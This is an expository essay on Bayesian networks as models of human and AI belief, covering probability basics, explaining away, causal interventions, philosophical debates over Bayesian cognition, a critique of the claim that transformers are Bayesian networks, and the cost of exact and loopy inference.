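# Bayesian Networks as Models of Human and AI Belief, and Their Limits for Advanced Agents

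## Degrees of belief, Bayesian networks and inference

A Bayesian network is a graph that represents uncertain beliefs about some part of the world. Each node stands for a variable, such as whether it rained last night. Arrows show which variables depend directly on which, and a table of probabilities at each node gives the strength of the dependence. Once someone observes the values of a few variables, the rules of probability determine new probabilities for all the others. The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the name in *Bayesian Networks* (1985), and the graphs soon became a standard tool for diagnosis and other reasoning under uncertainty. They are now also used in the theory of AI safety. *Math for AI Safety* (2026), by the mathematician Lionel Levine, introduces them in preparation for a theorem about recovering an agent's model of its surroundings from its behaviour. It is harder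 to say whether the beliefs of a person or a machine really have this form, and discussing that question precisely requires some probability theory.

### Credences and evidence

Belief comes in degrees, so a commuter may be almost certain that the trains are running but much less sure of getting a seat. Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence and express it as a number from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two norms for credences that most Bayesians accept. The first applies to an agent's credences at a single moment. If exactly one of a list of possibilities is true, the credences in them must not be negative and must sum to 1, and the credence in any broader proposition must equal the sum of the credences in the possibilities that make it true. The second norm, conditionalization, covers how credences change with evidence.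 When an agent learns a piece of evidence, it sets its credence in every possibility the evidence rules out to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. If one remaining possibility was twice as probable as another before, it still is afterwards. Neither norm determines the agent's initial credences, and Bayesians disagree about what else, if anything, constrains them.

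The conditional probability p(A | B), read "the probability of A given B", is the credence in A assuming that B is true. It equals p(A, B) / p(B), where p(A, B) is the probability that both are true. If p(A | B) equals p(A), then A and B are independent, and learning B does not change the credence in A. Bayesian networks rely almost entirely on conditional independence. A and B are independent conditional on a third fact C if, once the agent knows C, learning B does not change its credence in A.

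Bayes' rule follows from the definition of conditional probability by a line of algebra. For a hypothesis H and evidence e,

p(H | e) = p(e | H) × p(H) / p(e).

Here p(H) is the prior, the credence before the evidence, and p(H | e) is the posterior, the credence after it. The rule is useful because the quantities on the right are often much easier to estimate than the one on the left. Pearl (2009), in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, imagines hearing a gambler at the next table call out "twelve" and wondering whether the game is dice or roulette. Few people could estimate that probability directly, but a pair of dice gives twelve with probability 1/36, an American roulette wheel gives it with probability 1/38, and a count of the tables in the casino supplies the prior. If one table in ten is a dice table, the posterior for dice is about 0.105, barely above the prior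 of 0.1, because twelve is nearly as likely in one game as in the other.

### The joint distribution

An agent's credences about several variables are fully described by the joint distribution, which assigns a probability to every combination of the variables' values. Suppose that on a given night a house has a 0.1 probability of being robbed, its alarm has an independent 0.05 probability of developing a fault, and the alarm rings if and only if there is a robbery or a fault. Only four combinations of robbery, fault and alarm are possible.

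| Robbery | Fault | Alarm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | rings | 0.005 |
| yes | no | rings | 0.095 |
| no | yes | rings | 0.045 |
| no | no | silent | 0.855 |

The other four, such as a robbery in which the alarm doesn't ring, have probability zero. This table is enough to compute any probability involving the three variables, by adding rows and, for conditional probabilities, dividing. For instance, the probability that the alarm rings is 0.005 + 0.095 + 0.045 = 0.145.

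The table's size is a problem because n yes-or-no variables require 2^n rows. For 20 variables that makes 1,048,576 rows, and since their probabilities must sum to 1, the modeller has to supply 1,048,575 of them. Pearl (1986) points out in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* that such a table is hard to use as well as to store. Finding the probability that a single one of the 20 variables is true means adding up half the table, which is more than half a million rows.

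### How a graph shrinks the table

The chain rule of probability breaks any joint distribution into a product of conditional probabilities. Put the variables in some order, and then

p(x1, ..., xn) = p(x1) × p(x2 | x1) × ... × p(xn | x1, ..., xn−1).

This factorization holds for every distribution and every order of the variables, but it doesn't by itself reduce how many numbers are needed, since the last factor alone needs one for each combination of values of all the earlier variables. Fewer are needed when a variable depends on only a few of the earlier ones, so that the rest add no information about it once those few are known. Those few are called its parents, and the modeller draws an arrow from each parent to the variable. Arrows run only from earlier variables to later ones, so no chain of arrows can lead back to its starting point.

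A Bayesian network is a graph without cycles, together with a table of conditional probabilities for each node, such that

p(x1, ..., xn) = product over all i of p(xi | parents of xi).

In the alarm example, this gives p(robbery, fault, alarm) = p(robbery) × p(fault) × p(alarm | robbery, fault), with one arrow from robbery to alarm and one from fault to alarm.

This factorization holds exactly when the distribution satisfies the Markov condition, which means that each node, given the values of its parents, is independent of all other variables except its descendants (those reachable from it by following the arrows forwards). Pearl's usual illustration has five variables. The season affects whether it rains and whether a garden sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. Wetness is the only parent of slipperiness,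 so someone who already knows that the pavement is wet learns nothing more about how slippery it is from hearing the season or whether the sprinkler is on. With four seasons and yes-or-no values for the other variables, a full probability table needs 63 numbers and the network needs 17.

If none of the 20 yes-or-no variables has more than three parents, each node needs at most 2^3 = 8 probabilities, one for each combination of its parents' values. The whole network then needs at most 20 × 8 = 160 numbers, compared with 1,048,575 for the full table. (The exact maximum is 143, because the first three variables in the order have fewer than three predecessors.) This saving depends on the cap on parents. A node with k parents needs 2^k numbers in general, and a graph in which every variable depends directly on all its predecessors needs as many numbers as the full table. Pearl responded to this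 problem in 1986 by arguing that people tend to group causes into small clusters and to think of them as combining in a few standard ways. In a "noisy OR", for example, any one of the k causes is likely to bring about the effect, and about k numbers are enough.

The order in which variables are added also affects how many arrows the graph needs. If the modeller starts with the alarm and then adds robbery and fault, robbery depends on the alarm, and fault depends on both the alarm and robbery. This graph has three arrows, whereas adding robbery and fault first requires only two for the same distribution. In a more extreme example from Pearl, a detector lights up if any of n coins lands heads. If the coins come first, the only arrows run from each coin to the detector, but if the detector comes first, an arrow joins every pair of variables. People nonetheless tend to draw similar graphs, which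 Pearl attributes to their putting causes before effects.

### Explaining away

Suppose the alarm rings. This rules out the last row of the table, and the three remaining rows have a total probability of 0.145. Robbery accounts for 0.100 of that, so its probability rises from 0.10 to 0.100 / 0.145, or 0.69. The probability of a fault also rises, from 0.05 to 0.34. Then an engineer reports that the alarm is faulty. Only the first and third rows remain, with a total probability of 0.050, of which robbery accounts for 0.005, so the probability of robbery falls back to 0.10. A faulty alarm rings whether or not there is a robbery, so the ringing is no longer evidence of one. If the engineer had found no fault, the robbery would have been certain.

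In this pattern, called explaining away, confirming one cause of an observed event lowers the probability of another. Robbery and fault are independent until their common effect is observed. Kim and Pearl (1983) introduced the pattern with a story in *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*. A neighbour phones Mr. Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is sounding. Holmes remembers that an earthquake set it off last time, and as he drives home he hears a radio report of an earthquake, which makes a burglary less likely. Statisticians know the same effect as selection bias or Berkson's paradox. If a graduate school admits students who have either high grades or unusual musical talent, grades and talent will be negatively correlated among its students even if they are unrelated in the general population.

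*Explaining 'explaining away'* (Wellman and Henrion, 1993) analyses the opposite case, where confirming one cause of an effect raises belief in another. Suppose a vault normally opens only when two people turn their keys. If a guard finds it open, learning that one key was used makes it more likely that the other was used too. Whether confirming one cause raises or lowers belief in the other depends on how the causes combine to produce the effect, which is specified in the effect's probability table and cannot be determined from the arrows alone.

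The figure of 0.69 also depends heavily on the high prior. *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* gives an example with a lower prior, in which a burglary has a probability of one in ten thousand on any given night, the alarm detects 95% of burglaries, and it goes off on 1% of nights without one. In that example, the alarm raises the probability of a burglary almost a hundredfold, but only to just under 1%.

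All these calculations are examples of inference, which means computing the probabilities of some variables given the observed values of others. Inference can go from cause to effect, from effect to cause, or, as here, from one cause to another. With three variables it takes a few additions, but in large networks it can require too much computation to be practical.

### Latent variables

Many useful networks contain variables that nobody observes. When a doctor infers an infection from a fever and a rash, the infection is a latent variable, included in the model because it helps to explain the observations. A latent variable can also make the model much smaller. Suppose a single disease accounts for all the dependence among ten yes-or-no symptoms. With the disease in the network, each symptom has one parent, and the model needs 21 numbers, one for the disease and two for each symptom. Without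 the disease, each symptom generally remains informative about every other, whatever else the doctor knows, so the graph needs an arrow between every pair of symptoms and the model needs 1,023 numbers.

Pearl observed in 1985 that people constantly invent hidden causes, such as the ego, elementary particles and supreme beings. He treated such a construct as a name for a place in memory that summarizes how the visible variables interact. Once its value is known, the reasoner can treat those variables as independent. He conjectured that people search so persistently for causal models because they want this computational convenience. Alongside this conjecture, he published a mathematical result in 1986. If some tree of hidden causes reproduces the dependencies among the observed variables, then the pairwise dependencies are enough to recover the shape of the tree. The modeller must still interpret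 what each hidden node stands for, such as "infection".

### Observing a variable and setting it

So far an arrow has meant only that one variable helps to predict another in a certain order. Most people who draw these graphs also mean that the parent causes the child. The difference matters when someone acts. Suppose the owner of the house presses a test button that makes the alarm ring whatever else is happening. The alarm rings as before, but the probability of a robbery stays at 0.10 because the owner knows that the button made it ring.

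To compute the effect of an intervention like this, one deletes the arrows that point into the variable, fixes its value, and leaves the rest of the network alone. In the formula, the factor p(alarm | robbery, fault) drops out, and p(robbery) × p(fault) remains. Likewise, a passer-by who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the season is probably dry and that it has probably not rained, but the person who has just switched it on can infer neither. Randomized trials use this principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains. When a coin flip decides which patients take a drug, their education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it, so the network has no arrows from those variables to taking the drug.

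A causal Bayesian network is a Bayesian network that gives the right answer for every such intervention. It rests on the substantial assumption that each node's dependence on its parents is a separate mechanism that could be altered without disturbing the others. Even a perfectly accurate joint distribution cannot establish this. In the pavement example, reversing the arrow from season to rain produces a graph that fits exactly the same set of distributions, so no amount of passive observation could distinguish the two graphs. But making it rain would change the season only in the reversed graph. Determining the arrow's direction requires extra information, either from an experiment or from knowing which variable comes first in time.

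### A tool and a model of the mind

The American biologist Sewall Wright was working on graphs of causes and probabilities in the 1920s, decades before the term "Bayesian network" existed. The version that took hold in AI came from Pearl's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines* (1982), he attacked what he called a myth among AI researchers, that a computational model of uncertain reasoning must distort or ignore some of the principles of probability. That paper dealt with trees, in which no variable has more than one parent. His work with Kim a year later allowed several parents. Pearl introduced the name in 1985 to stress that the input probabilities are subjective, that updating relies on Bayes' rule, and that reasoning from causes differs from reasoning from evidence. His book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988)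 collected the methods, though Charniak (1991) thought they had still not spread much beyond the researchers who developed them.

Pearl intended the networks from the start as both a model of human thought and an engineering tool. The 1985 paper opens by describing an attempt to model how people integrate evidence from several sources into one coherent interpretation. An important early application was reading, where a reader combines expectations about meaning with the marks on the page. Pearl observed that people answer quickly and reliably when asked how likely a patient with a certain disease is to develop a certain complication, but hesitate when asked for the probability that a long list of propositions is all true. They can also usually judge whether one fact bears on another, even when they are reluctant to give a number. He concluded that human knowledge consists of small clusters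 of related propositions, and that people query and update it by mentally tracing links in a graph. He based this on informal observations of what people find natural, and the papers themselves report no experiments to support them.

Pearl later described Bayesian networks differently, as models of the environment. In *Bayesian Networks* (2011), an encyclopedia entry he had drafted by 1997, he contrasts them with rule-based systems and neural networks, which he classes as models of the reasoning process. He also considers whether anything like a Bayesian network exists in the brain. He suggests that people may not hold a large network, and may instead assemble small ones from stored fragments when a problem requires them.

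## What it can mean to say that an agent's beliefs form a Bayesian network

Someone who calls an agent's beliefs a Bayesian network might mean something other than either of Pearl's two descriptions, and evidence for one meaning can be irrelevant to another. For example, a doctor's patient may have an infection, a reaction to a drug, or both. Infections can cause fever and rashes, but in this simplified example drug reactions cause only rashes. The matching network has four yes-or-no variables and three arrows, which run from infection to fever, infection to rash, and drug reaction to rash.

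### Any coherent beliefs fit some network

At its weakest, the description could mean only that some Bayesian network represents the doctor's credences. This is true of any doctor whose credences are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. By the chain rule, one can put the four variables in any of their 24 possible orders, draw an arrow to each variable from every earlier one, and fill in the tables so that the network reproduces her joint distribution exactly. The graph has six arrows and needs 15 numbers, as many as the full joint table. A doctor with coherent but baseless medical beliefs would fit such a network equally well. In this sense, the description adds nothing to the claim that the doctor's credences are coherent.

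Missing arrows restrict which credences an agent can have. The three-arrow graph needs only eight numbers, and very few joint distributions satisfy its Markov condition. If a doctor with this network learns only that a patient has a fever, her credence in a drug reaction doesn't change. Once she has seen a rash, however, learning of a fever normally lowers that credence, an effect called explaining away. If her credences change in some other way, she doesn't have this network.

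Even so, her credences don't settle the direction of every arrow. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, showed how to tell whether two graphs are equivalent. According to *Generative Flow Networks* (2025), they are equivalent if and only if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same v-structures. In a v-structure, two nodes with no arrow between them both have arrows to a third. The arrows from infection and drug reaction to the rash form a v-structure, so reversing either one would change what the network implies.

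A modeller can reverse the arrow from infection to fever, like the one from season to rain in the pavement example. Suppose the doctor's credence in an infection is 0.1, and she expects a fever in 80% of infected patients and 5% of the rest. Her credence in a fever is then 0.125, and her credence in an infection is 0.64 given a fever and about 0.02 given a normal temperature. A network with an arrow from infection to fever stores the first three numbers, and one with an arrow from fever to infection stores the other three. Both give the same answer to every diagnostic question. If the arrows are causal, though, the networks give different answers about interventions, such as giving a new patient a drug that guarantees a normal temperature. With the arrow from infection to fever, her credence in an infection stays at 0.1. With the reverse arrow it drops to about 0.02, which implies that she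 should prescribe fever medicine to treat infections.

A claim about how the doctor reaches her credences is another kind of claim, because two doctors could agree in every case even if one works through a network and the other consults a memorized list of symptoms and diagnoses.

### Five claims about the doctor

Taken literally, the description means that parts of the doctor's brain stand for infection, fever and the other variables, that something in her brain also stands for the arrows, and that her diagnostic thinking is inference over this structure. If someone could alter the state that stands for infection before she had looked for a rash, her expectation of a fever should change but her credence in a drug reaction should not. The literal claim is false if no such states exist, or if altering them has the wrong effects. It is false of the doctor with the memorized list, no matter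 how good her diagnoses are.

A more cautious claim is that her processing comes close to such inference in some domain, such as common childhood illnesses. Anyone making this claim has to name the domain and specify how much error is allowed, since otherwise any error could count as part of the approximation. Larger errors would refute the claim, as would good evidence that she works quite differently, perhaps by matching each patient to the most similar one she remembers.

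The as-if claim is only that the network predicts the doctor's diagnoses, whatever goes on in her head. Wrong predictions would refute it. If she has seen a rash and then learns that the patient is certainly having a drug reaction, the network predicts that her confidence in an infection will fall. The claim would be false of a doctor who regularly became more confident of an infection at that point.

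The normative claim is that the doctor ought to revise her credences as the network prescribes. Her mistakes don't count against this claim, just as bad arithmetic doesn't count against the rules of addition. But the claim needs a justification, which could fail. A common one is that a person with incoherent credences will accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, object that this argument assumes a set of bets is worth the sum of the values of the individual bets, which is false for someone averse to risk. An opponent could also try to show that a doctor with ten minutes per patient gets more diagnoses right by following a simpler rule.

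Finally, the doctor can serve as a test case. Suppose a hospital wants a procedure for finding out what its doctors really think, and wants it to work on anyone it might hire. If a doctor who reasons with a Bayesian network could exist, the procedure has to work on her, even if surveys show that real doctors think differently. To dismiss the test case, one would have to show that no such doctor could exist, perhaps because the inference would take too long, or that the hospital could reliably avoid hiring her. A procedure that works on her may still fail on other doctors. Alignment researchers use Bayesian networks as test cases like this when they study how to get an AI to report what it knows.

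These claims are easy to confuse. A 2023 textbook, quoted in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, compares the human mind to a "diagnosing physician" faced with noisy and ambiguous data. The comparison describes how the mind behaves, but because many philosophers consider Bayesian inference central to rationality, it also seems to imply that the mind reasons well.

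### Marr's levels and Dennett's stance

In the 1970s the neuroscientist David Marr proposed studying any system that processes information at three levels. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, often as a mapping from inputs to outputs. The algorithmic level describes the representations and procedure that produce the outputs, and the implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out the procedure. The doctor's problem is to get from symptoms to credences about diseases. She might solve it by inference over a graph, by imagining many patients and counting, or by consulting her list, and neurons would implement any of these. The as-if claim is about the computational level and the literal claim is mainly about the algorithmic level, so the as-if claim can be true when the literal one is false.

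*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same scheme to AI. Researchers can inspect and alter every part of an artificial network, which they cannot do with a brain. But as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the network has billions of automatically tuned parameters, which make it hard to identify the procedure behind its decisions.

Jones and Love (2011) criticize Bayesian psychology that stays at the computational level, comparing it to behaviourism, which also set mechanisms aside. But a model that leaves out mechanisms is not therefore a convenient fiction. Williams and Drayson, in *Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science*, argue that whether a model describes mechanisms and whether one should believe it are separate questions. For example, some cicadas have life cycles that last a prime number of years, and biologists explain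 this by the advantage of rarely coinciding with the cycles of other species. This explanation can be true even though it leaves out the insects' physiology. Similarly, if a doctor's credences moved as a certain network predicts, that would be a fact about her, whatever mechanism produced it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further, arguing that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail by taking the intentional stance really does have beliefs. To take this stance towards something is to work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and then predict that it will act rationally on them. On this view, a well-supported as-if claim is already a claim about what the doctor believes, and nobody has to find an infection node in her brain. *Metaphysics of the Bayesian Mind* defends a related position, that norms of rationality are part of what belief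 is. If so, the normative claim isn't wholly separate from the descriptive ones, because a creature that violated the norms everywhere might not count as having beliefs.

The stance needs some restriction because one can apply it to anything. *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (Rescorla, 2024) adapts Dennett's example of a lectern. One could "explain" why the lectern stays put by attributing to it a strong desire to be in the best place in the universe and a high credence that it is already there. The prediction is correct, but we can make it from physics without attributing any beliefs. The stance is useful for predicting what the doctor will do, because anyone who knows that she has seen a rash and has read that the patient started penicillin on Monday can guess her next question, and nobody could do that from a map of her neurons.

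### Realists and instrumentalists

When a Bayesian model of a mental process predicts well, realists infer that the mind contains credences and updates them roughly as the model describes, while instrumentalists regard the model as a tool for prediction. Colombo and colleagues argue against realists such as the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who has written that "the brain is literally Bayesian". On their reconstruction, the usual case for Bayesian models is that the senses deliver noisy data that fit many different states of the world, so the brain has to handle uncertainty, and Bayesian inference is the best way to do that. They accept that the brain handles uncertainty but deny that this favors a Bayesian explanation of how it does so, since at least five other mathematical frameworks are available and Bayesian psychologists rarely discuss them.

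One alternative is imprecise probability, which represents a belief by a range of probabilities instead of a single number. It accounts better for people's choices in an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportions. People don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, so if they have precise credences, their credence in drawing red must be 0.5 for both. They should then be indifferent between the urns, yet most prefer to bet on red from the urn whose contents they know. Someone who has a range of probabilities for the unknown urn and judges each bet by its lowest probability of winning would share that preference.

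Colombo and colleagues also express their case as a Bayesian network with three variables: whether an alternative explanation of the evidence exists, whether the Bayesian theory of mind is true, and whether the evidence turns up. Let a be the probability that an alternative exists and β the probability that the Bayesian theory is true even so. If there is no alternative, they take the theory to be true, which gives it a prior of

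h = aβ + (1 − a).

They assume that the theory entails the evidence. If the evidence would turn up with probability α were the theory false, the posterior is

h / (h + α(1 − h)).

For example, if a is 0.9, β is 0.2 and α is 0.5, the prior is 0.28 and the evidence raises it only to 0.44. But ten independent successes of the same kind would raise it above 0.99. Colombo and colleagues anticipate this and reply that the successes of Bayesian psychology may not be independent, and that the theory doesn't entail them without extra assumptions. Both replies are reasonable, but the conclusion still depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

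Rescorla, defending realism, replies that when a theory explains things well, we have some reason to think it at least approximately true, and that this applies to Bayesian psychology as much as to physics. Bayesian models can also explain some apparent counterexamples. When two objects weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier, which seems anti-Bayesian because people expect larger things to weigh more. Colombo and colleagues list this illusion as evidence against Bayesian models, but Rescorla cites a Bayesian model that explains it through estimates of relative density.

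The philosopher Ned Block doubts that success of this kind can show that a system performs Bayesian inference rather than merely simulating it. He cites a study of pea plants whose roots were divided between two pots with the same average supply of nutrients, steady in one and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the steady pot when nutrients were plentiful and more in the variable pot when nutrients were scarce. Expected utility theory can recommend exactly this, yet pea plants have no nervous system in which to represent a probability. Rescorla replies that the plants respond to real frequencies in the soil and that nobody has produced a Bayesian model of root growth, with a stated prior, that predicts anything further.

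Rescorla's more interesting argument is that realism can explain changes in behaviour. In one experiment, people judged how far they had travelled in virtual reality, and their judgments drifted towards the average distance in that session. They received almost no feedback, so rewards can't easily explain the drift. A realist can say that their prior for distance shifted to match the distances they had travelled. Block objects that a system able to simulate a prior might also simulate a change of prior. That is possible, but as Rescorla points out, this proposal predicts no particular change until someone builds it into a model.

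This gives some support to the approximate claim for perception and navigation. Diagnosis is less like Rescorla's best cases, and he allows that high-level decisions may follow Bayesian norms less closely. The realist also doesn't expect the brain to store each probability explicitly. Groups of neurons might encode a distribution through its mean and variance, or through how often they enter various states, but neuroscientists haven't yet confirmed any one scheme.

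The dispute is also largely not about networks. The philosopher David Danks has argued that many mental representations are graphical models, the family to which Bayesian networks belong. Colombo and colleagues leave this view out of their argument because a mind could use such a graph without updating it in a Bayesian way. For example, the doctor might know which conditions cause which symptoms and still weigh the evidence badly.

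### What it takes to contain a network

The literal claim needs an account of when a physical system carries out a particular computation. An early account required a mapping from the system's states to the computation's states under which each step of one matches a step of the other. Critics showed that such mappings are too easy to find. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, also require the match to hold when the system is altered. Altering the physical system and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the alteration and then running the computation with it.

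They illustrate this with a small neural network that implements a procedure. The procedure takes two pairs of binary digits, checks whether the digits in each pair match, and then checks whether the two answers agree. One of the intermediate answers corresponds to whether two particular units in the network have equal values. Overwriting these units with their values from a different input changes the network's output just as overwriting that answer would change the procedure's. Something in a doctor's brain would have to pass a similar test to count as an infection node.

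But the test gets easier to pass the more complicated the mapping is allowed to be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the mapping may be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions one exists between any neural network and any algorithm. They also found such mappings in practice. For the task of working out which of two people named in a sentence is receiving something, their mappings passed the interference test 100% of the time on language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all. Restricting the mapping to linear functions removes the problem, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they don't for some concepts. Still, they found that simpler mappings were enough for a perfect score as training went on, so the simplicity of the mapping may reveal something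 about what a model has learnt.

### Are transformers Bayesian networks?

Coppola (2026), in *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, makes the strongest literal claim about AI. Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, process text in layers. In each layer, an attention step brings information to each position in the text from other positions, and a feed-forward step then transforms the result at each position separately. Coppola identifies these two steps with belief propagation, Pearl's algorithm in which each node repeatedly combines messages from its neighbours into a new credence. On this account, attention collects the messages and the feed-forward step combines them.

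The combining rule uses log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because the log-odds from independent pieces of evidence add. If the doctor starts at even odds on an infection, and one test alone would raise her credence to 0.8 while another alone would lower it to 0.4, the two together raise it to 0.73. The sigmoid function converts log-odds back into probabilities, which is why Coppola's theorem is about transformers with sigmoid feed-forward steps. According to the theorem, each layer of such a transformer performs one round of weighted belief propagation on an "implicit factor graph", whatever the transformer's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A factor graph is a relative of the Bayesian network that may contain loops. This one has a node for each position in the text, and its links come from the attention step and its strengths from the feed-forward weights. Coppola proved the theorem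 in Lean, a system for checking proofs by computer, and calls the proof "definitional". The graph is built from the transformer's own computation, so the two match by construction.

The theorem covers fewer transformers than the title suggests. The feed-forward step in Coppola's account of belief propagation is

σ(w0 · logit(m0) + w1 · logit(m1) + b),

where σ is the sigmoid, m0 and m1 are the incoming messages and logit takes their log-odds. The standard sigmoid step that Coppola sets out later in the paper is σ(W2 · σ(W1x + b1) + b2), which doesn't take the log-odds of its input x. It couldn't in general, because log-odds exist only for numbers between 0 and 1 and the values inside an ordinary transformer can be of any size. What the theorem describes is an idealized transformer whose internal values are already probabilities. Most language models don't use sigmoid feed-forward steps anyway,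 and Coppola describes the common alternatives, ReLU and GELU, as merely "compatible" with belief propagation.

Coppola also trained a transformer with about 5,000 parameters on 18,000 random two-variable graphs. On 2,000 new graphs, its answers differed from the exact probabilities by less than 0.001 on average. This shows that a transformer can learn to solve a very small inference problem when the input specifies the graph. But the model used ReLU, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and Coppola accepts that its internal values may not correspond to the quantities in belief propagation.

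Even if the theorem did apply to a language model trained on medical textbooks, it wouldn't show whether the model believes that drugs can cause rashes. The theorem would be equally true of the model before training, when its weights were random, or after training on horoscopes. By Bayes' rule, a fact that is equally probable under every hypothesis about the model's beliefs can't favour any of them. The implicit graph also can't be a set of medical beliefs. Given the words "the patient has a rash", it has nodes for the positions of "patient" and "has" but none for an infection, and since attention depends on the text, a new sentence produces a new graph.

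Coppola responds to the objection that the result is trivial by arguing that nobody designed transformers to perform belief propagation, so the match is a discovery. But the discovery would be about the architecture, and would apply to every model built on it, whatever the model has learnt. To learn about a particular model's beliefs, researchers need to find a property that its weights have and random weights lack. Coppola suggests a few such properties for a transformer that reasons over structured knowledge. Some attention heads (the separate units of an attention step) should pick out a single neighbour by matching one stored index, and the feed-forward weights should add log-odds. Researchers could check a trained model for these properties and might not find them.

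## The cost of inference and the shortcuts that make it affordable

A doctor who reasons with a Bayesian network, even approximately, has to finish the inference before the patient leaves. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people can't reason this way because it takes too many numbers. To conditionalize on a piece of evidence, an agent needs a credence in the evidence and another in the evidence together with the proposition it wants to update. Ten pieces of evidence, each either true or false, can combine in 2^10 = 1,024 ways. Harman thought the agent would need a stored credence for every combination, and a separate set for each proposition it wanted to update. With thirty pieces of evidence, each set has more than a billion members. He concluded that people mostly either believe things or don't, and that the strength of a belief is a by-product of how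 hard it would be to give up.

Staffel (2012), in *Can there be reasoning with degrees of belief?*, replies that people can produce these credences when they need them. Someone may have credences of 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.15 that each of four horses will win, then learn that the favourite definitely won't. She can rescale the other three to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on the spot. In another example, a racing fan is 80% confident that a driver will finish second, hears that he is short of fuel, and drops to 5% based on general knowledge of racing. That is plausible, but getting from general knowledge to a new credence is itself inference, and the example leaves open how the fan does it with so little computation.

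Millgram (1991), in *Harman's Hardness Arguments*, answers Harman with Bayesian networks. Millgram's beliefs about the corner grocery store bear on his beliefs about East Asian politics only through whether the newspaper he buys at the store is a genuine copy of *The New York Times*. Once he is sure that it is, he can ignore the store when he thinks about East Asian politics. Harman's count is right for a mind in which every belief bears directly on every other, but most people's beliefs aren't like that. Sparse connections solve the storage problem, because a network whose nodes have few parents needs few probabilities. But they don't show that updating is fast, which depends on the shape of the graph.

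### Message passing on a tree

Updating is fast in a tree, where no node has more than one parent. In Pearl's 1982 method, each node exchanges short messages with its neighbours and does a little arithmetic on what it receives. For example, an infection may cause a fever and a cough, and a fever usually makes a cheap thermometer read high. A doctor's credence in an infection is 0.1. She expects a fever in 80% of infected patients and 5% of others, and a cough in 70% of infected patients and 10% of others. The thermometer reads high for 90% of patients with a fever and 10% of those without. When it reads high, the update passes through the tree in four steps.

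1. The message from the thermometer to fever is the pair (0.9, 0.1), the probability of a high reading with a fever and without one.
2. The fever node works out how probable the reading was with an infection, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and without one, 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14. It passes the pair (0.74, 0.14) up to infection.
3. The infection node multiplies these by its prior probabilities, giving 0.1 × 0.74 = 0.074 and 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.126. Rescaled to sum to 1, they put the credence in an infection at 0.37.
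4. That credence goes down to cough, whose probability becomes 0.37 × 0.7 + 0.63 × 0.1 = 0.32, up from 0.16.

The infection node must also send a message to the fever node, but its credence of 0.37 already includes the thermometer reading. Sending that number back would count the reading twice and give a credence in fever of 0.81. Further rounds would push both credences higher still. Pearl's method avoids this by dividing out whatever a node contributed before sending a message back to it. The fever node then receives only the original 0.1, which gives the correct credence of 0.56.

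Because of this bookkeeping, each new piece of evidence crosses the tree once and then stops. The work at each node doesn't depend on the size of the tree. A yes-or-no node with three children, for example, stores 14 numbers and performs 18 multiplications per update. If all the nodes work at once, the total time is proportional to the length of the longest path. Kim and Pearl's later version also allows a node to have several parents, provided that no two nodes have more than one path between them.

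### What loops do

The pavement network breaks that condition, because the season affects wetness through both rain and the sprinkler. In an extreme version, the year has a wet half, when it always rains and the sprinkler stays off, and a dry half, when it never rains and the sprinkler stays on. The pavement is therefore always wet, but message passing puts the probability of wet pavement at 0.75. The wetness node receives separate probabilities of 0.5 for rain and 0.5 for the sprinkler, without the information that one of the two must be happening, and combines them as if they were independent.

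Pearl warned that messages might circulate around loops forever, or settle on credences that aren't the true posteriors. Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (2013), in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, ran the algorithm on networks with loops and compared the results with exact answers. On three of their four networks, the messages settled within about 9 to 15 rounds on average, and the credences were close to correct. One of these was ALARM, which medical experts built to monitor patients in intensive care. The fourth network, QMR-DT, connects about 600 diseases to about 4,000 findings. In all four cases they tried on this network, the credences for nearly every disease flipped back and forth between two values, and the right answer didn't always lie between them.

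Murphy and colleagues suspected that low priors kept the messages from settling, since a typical disease in QMR-DT has a prior probability of around one in a thousand. When they replaced these with random priors between 0 and 1, the messages settled and the answers were good. But most diseases really are rare, so the method worked only on an unrealistic version of the network. Simple repairs didn't help much. The average of the two values was usually wrong, and damping the messages sometimes made them settle on inaccurate credences.

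Other methods give exact answers on networks with loops. *Loopy Belief Propagation in Bayesian Networks* (2012) describes two of them. The first picks a variable that breaks the loop when its value is fixed, such as the season, runs message passing once for each possible value, and averages the results, weighted by each value's probability. If it takes k yes-or-no variables to break every loop, this method needs 2^k runs. The second groups the variables into overlapping clusters that form a tree, and passes messages between clusters. For the pavement network, the clusters are {season, rain, sprinkler}, {rain, sprinkler, wetness} and {wetness, slipperiness}. Each cluster needs its own joint table, so the largest cluster determines most of the computation.

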